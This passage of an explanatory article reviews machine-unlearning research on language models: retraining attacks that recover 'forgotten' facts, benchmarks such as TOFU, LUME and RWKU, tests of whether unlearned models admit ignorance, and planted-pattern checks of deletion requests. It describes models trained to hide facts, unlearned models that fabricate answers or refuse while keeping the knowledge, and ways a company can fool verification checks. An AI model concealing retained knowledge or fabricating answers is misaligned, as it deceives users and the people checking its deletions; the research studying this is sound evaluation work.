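The tests covered RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each applied to Llama 3 8B with settings that lowered its performance on other questions by at most 5 percent. The facts came from WMDP, a general exam and a list of 20th-century events and their years, and the model had learned all of them in pretraining. Recovery was at least 88 percent for every method.

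The 88 percent recovery rate includes lucky guesses, since a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 60 percent, for example, the unlearned model scores 88 percent of that, or about 53 percent. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from each score shows that the unlearned model has regained about 79 percent of what the original knew.

Stronger unlearning badly damaged the model without removing the facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model scored only 25 percent on questions about knowledge it was supposed to retain, yet retraining still recovered most of the event years.

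#### When retraining recovers nothing

A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because the facts may be there in a form that this retraining doesn't reach. Deeb and Roger tested one version of this possibility by training a model to hide facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays of invented people, then trained only the second half to conceal some birthdays and still give the others. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

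This shows that the test can find facts even when a model hides only some people's birthdays. Deeb and Roger warn that it might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering one fact would then do little to uncover the rest. A team could estimate how often this happens by building models that hide facts in several ways and reporting how much retraining recovers from each.

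### From invented authors to real people

Deeb and Roger also tried their three methods on randomly generated names and birth years that they had added by fine-tuning. Recovery was again high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25 percent, so retraining brought back very little for those two methods.

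The invented birthdays made two of the methods look far better than the real facts did. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so that later training can reverse the changes. But the birthdays were their only set of fine-tuned facts, and another difference could also explain the gap. A random birthday appears in one place, while the year of a famous event appears in thousands of documents and is connected to much else that the model knows. Running the retraining test on Hubble's biographies could help separate these explanations, because the people in them are mostly invented but the model learned about them in pretraining.

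For now, success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove facts learned in pretraining. Failure is more informative, since TOFU's task is probably easier than removing those facts. TOFU's invented authors have also been public since January 2024, so a newer model may have trained on them before anyone fine-tunes it. In that case, a reference model built from it would also have learned about them.

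Other benchmarks use real people, and *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses both real and invented ones. One task has short biographies of invented people, with personal details such as an address that combines a street address from one American state with a city and postcode from another. A second has real biographies of 100 to 200 words from Wikipedia. There are 203 documents to forget and 202 to retain for the invented people, and 295 and 294 for the real ones.

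With both tasks, researchers can compare a method on invented and real people in the same benchmark. But the model's training data before the fine-tuning probably included text about many of the real people. A reference model fine-tuned without their biographies would still produce some of the facts, so an unlearned model that matched it would show only that the method had undone the fine-tuning. Someone who asks a company to delete their data would also want what the model had learned earlier removed.

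RWKU tests whether models can forget 200 celebrities they learned about in pretraining. According to Thaker and colleagues, the benchmark names the people but doesn't specify which training data to remove, and it also requires the model to keep facts about closely related subjects. Without a defined forget set, there is no reference model, even in principle, and nobody can say how much a model should still know about a celebrity's film after forgetting the celebrity. Thaker and colleagues report that the benchmark's own baseline methods could not remove knowledge of the celebrities while preserving the related facts.

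*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) measured how much text models could reproduce before any unlearning. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 8,513 short passages from 50 works that were candidates for unlearning, and counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing it. Only 599 passages, or 7 percent, met that threshold. The figure for Olmo 3 7B was also about 7 percent, on a slightly smaller set of works.

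A developer could therefore remove most of what a model can recite by targeting a small part of each work. The model might still know the facts in the other 93 percent. The researchers also built CleanSlate-QA, a set of questions about the content of the works, to check how much factual knowledge an unlearning method preserves. Before unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 26 percent of these questions correctly in at least one of five attempts. A developer has to say whether a certificate covers removing a text or removing the facts in it.

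### Whether unlearned models admit what they lack

A model that has forgotten something should ideally say so. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions and found that current methods rarely produce models that do. The researchers asked open questions, counted how often each model refused or said it didn't know, and then asked a follow-up to see whether the refusal held.

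| Method | Refused at first | Still refused after a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions but almost never led the model to admit ignorance. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the model made up a description. Adding training on "I don't know" produced many refusals, but most of them disappeared when the researchers asked again. With that training alone, the model often refused open questions but still chose the right answers to multiple-choice questions, so it had kept much of the knowledge.

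Some models only appeared to admit ignorance. In one test, the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and models unlearned with gradient ascent and similar methods chose it very often. They chose it about as often when the researchers replaced that option's text with a sentence about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models picked "I don't know" about one time in five, as expected by chance, because they had learned to avoid the first four positions.

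Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, starts with a model that has gone through RMU. It takes the model's internal state from 20 questions that the model refused, then trains the model to enter a similar state whenever it processes text from the forget set. Refusals held up much better after this training. When ReVa was combined with another unlearning method, BLUR, the model still refused 63 percent of the time after the follow-up.

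A stable refusal is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger retrained models that had gone through RMU and recovered most of the WMDP facts. Gu and colleagues did not test whether retraining could also recover facts after ReVa. If it can, the model is refusing to state facts it still has, much like the models researchers trained to keep secrets.

This standard also conflicts with TOFU's. A reference model may fabricate an answer about an author it has never read about, so a perfect copy of it would too. Gu and colleagues would call that answer dishonest. A model that refuses only when asked about the forgotten people also reveals who they are. The team could avoid this by training both its model and the reference model to abstain about every composer they don't know, including the withheld ones. The two models should then refuse equally often, and any remaining difference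 would suggest incomplete forgetting.

### Checking a deletion request from outside

Someone who asks a company to delete their data usually can't inspect the model or train a reference model. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) proposes that users add a hidden pattern to their data before giving it to the company. A model trained on that data learns to respond in a particular way whenever the pattern appears. After asking for deletion, the user checks whether the model still responds that way.

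The user is testing whether the company deleted the data. Suppose the user picked the planted response at random from ten possible responses. A model that had never trained on the data would give that response 10 percent of the time, and one that had kept it might do so 80 percent of the time. The user tries ten inputs and concludes that the company kept the data if at least five produce the planted response. If the trials are independent, the user will wrongly accuse an honest company about 0.2 percent of the time and miss a dishonest one about 0.6 percent of the time. Several users can also combine their results.

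The 80 percent is the weak point, for the same reason as with canaries. The user knows the false positive rate from the random choice, but can estimate the 80 percent only by testing the model before asking for deletion. If the model doesn't respond to the pattern in that first test, testing it again after deletion can't show anything.

This approach doesn't help people who didn't mark their data. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that existing checks generally require changes to the data before training, and that most cover only a small set of examples chosen in advance. Even a successful check shows only that the model no longer responds to the planted pattern, and the model may still retain other information about the person, such as their address.

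*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a company can get around both of the main types of check the paper identifies and still keep the information it was supposed to delete. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides the checks into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters, and describes weaknesses in both. If the planted response survives a deletion request, the user has strong evidence that the company did not comply, but its disappearance is much weaker evidence that the company did, especially if the company had a reason to cheat.

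### Leaving the data out from the start

A developer who leaves the data out of training gets the reference model that unlearning tries to imitate. The certificate then no longer depends entirely on tests, because it can again rest on the premise that no text about the subject entered the training data. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining for an existing model. A developer can filter the data for a new model, but must know what to leave out before training begins.

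*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a way to keep a model from learning to connect facts with the names of any people, places or events. Before pretraining, a program replaces every name it finds with a placeholder. The researchers then train a model from scratch on the altered text. When a user asks a question, the program replaces the names in the question and in any documents supplied with it, then restores the names in the finished answer. The aim is a model that takes its facts from the supplied documents instead of its memory.

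If Kessavel's biography were in the training data, such a model would read it with his name removed, and his name would also be removed from any later question about him. The model would then have no name to connect the question to the biography. This gives good reason to think the model doesn't know about him, provided that the program finds the names. It could miss a misspelled one, and a passage can identify a composer by describing his best-known opera. The City 50337 experiment shows that a model can sometimes work out what a meaningless label stands for, though that model already knew about Paris under its real name.

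The drawback is that the model also lacks ordinary facts, such as where Brahms was born, unless someone gives it a document that includes them. Leaving out only selected subjects preserves more of the model's knowledge, but the developer then has to find every text about those subjects and consider what the model could infer from the rest. Neither approach helps if a request to remove information arrives after training, when the developer has to retrain without the data or rely on unlearning. The evidence so far suggests that unlearning usually leaves much of the knowledge in place.
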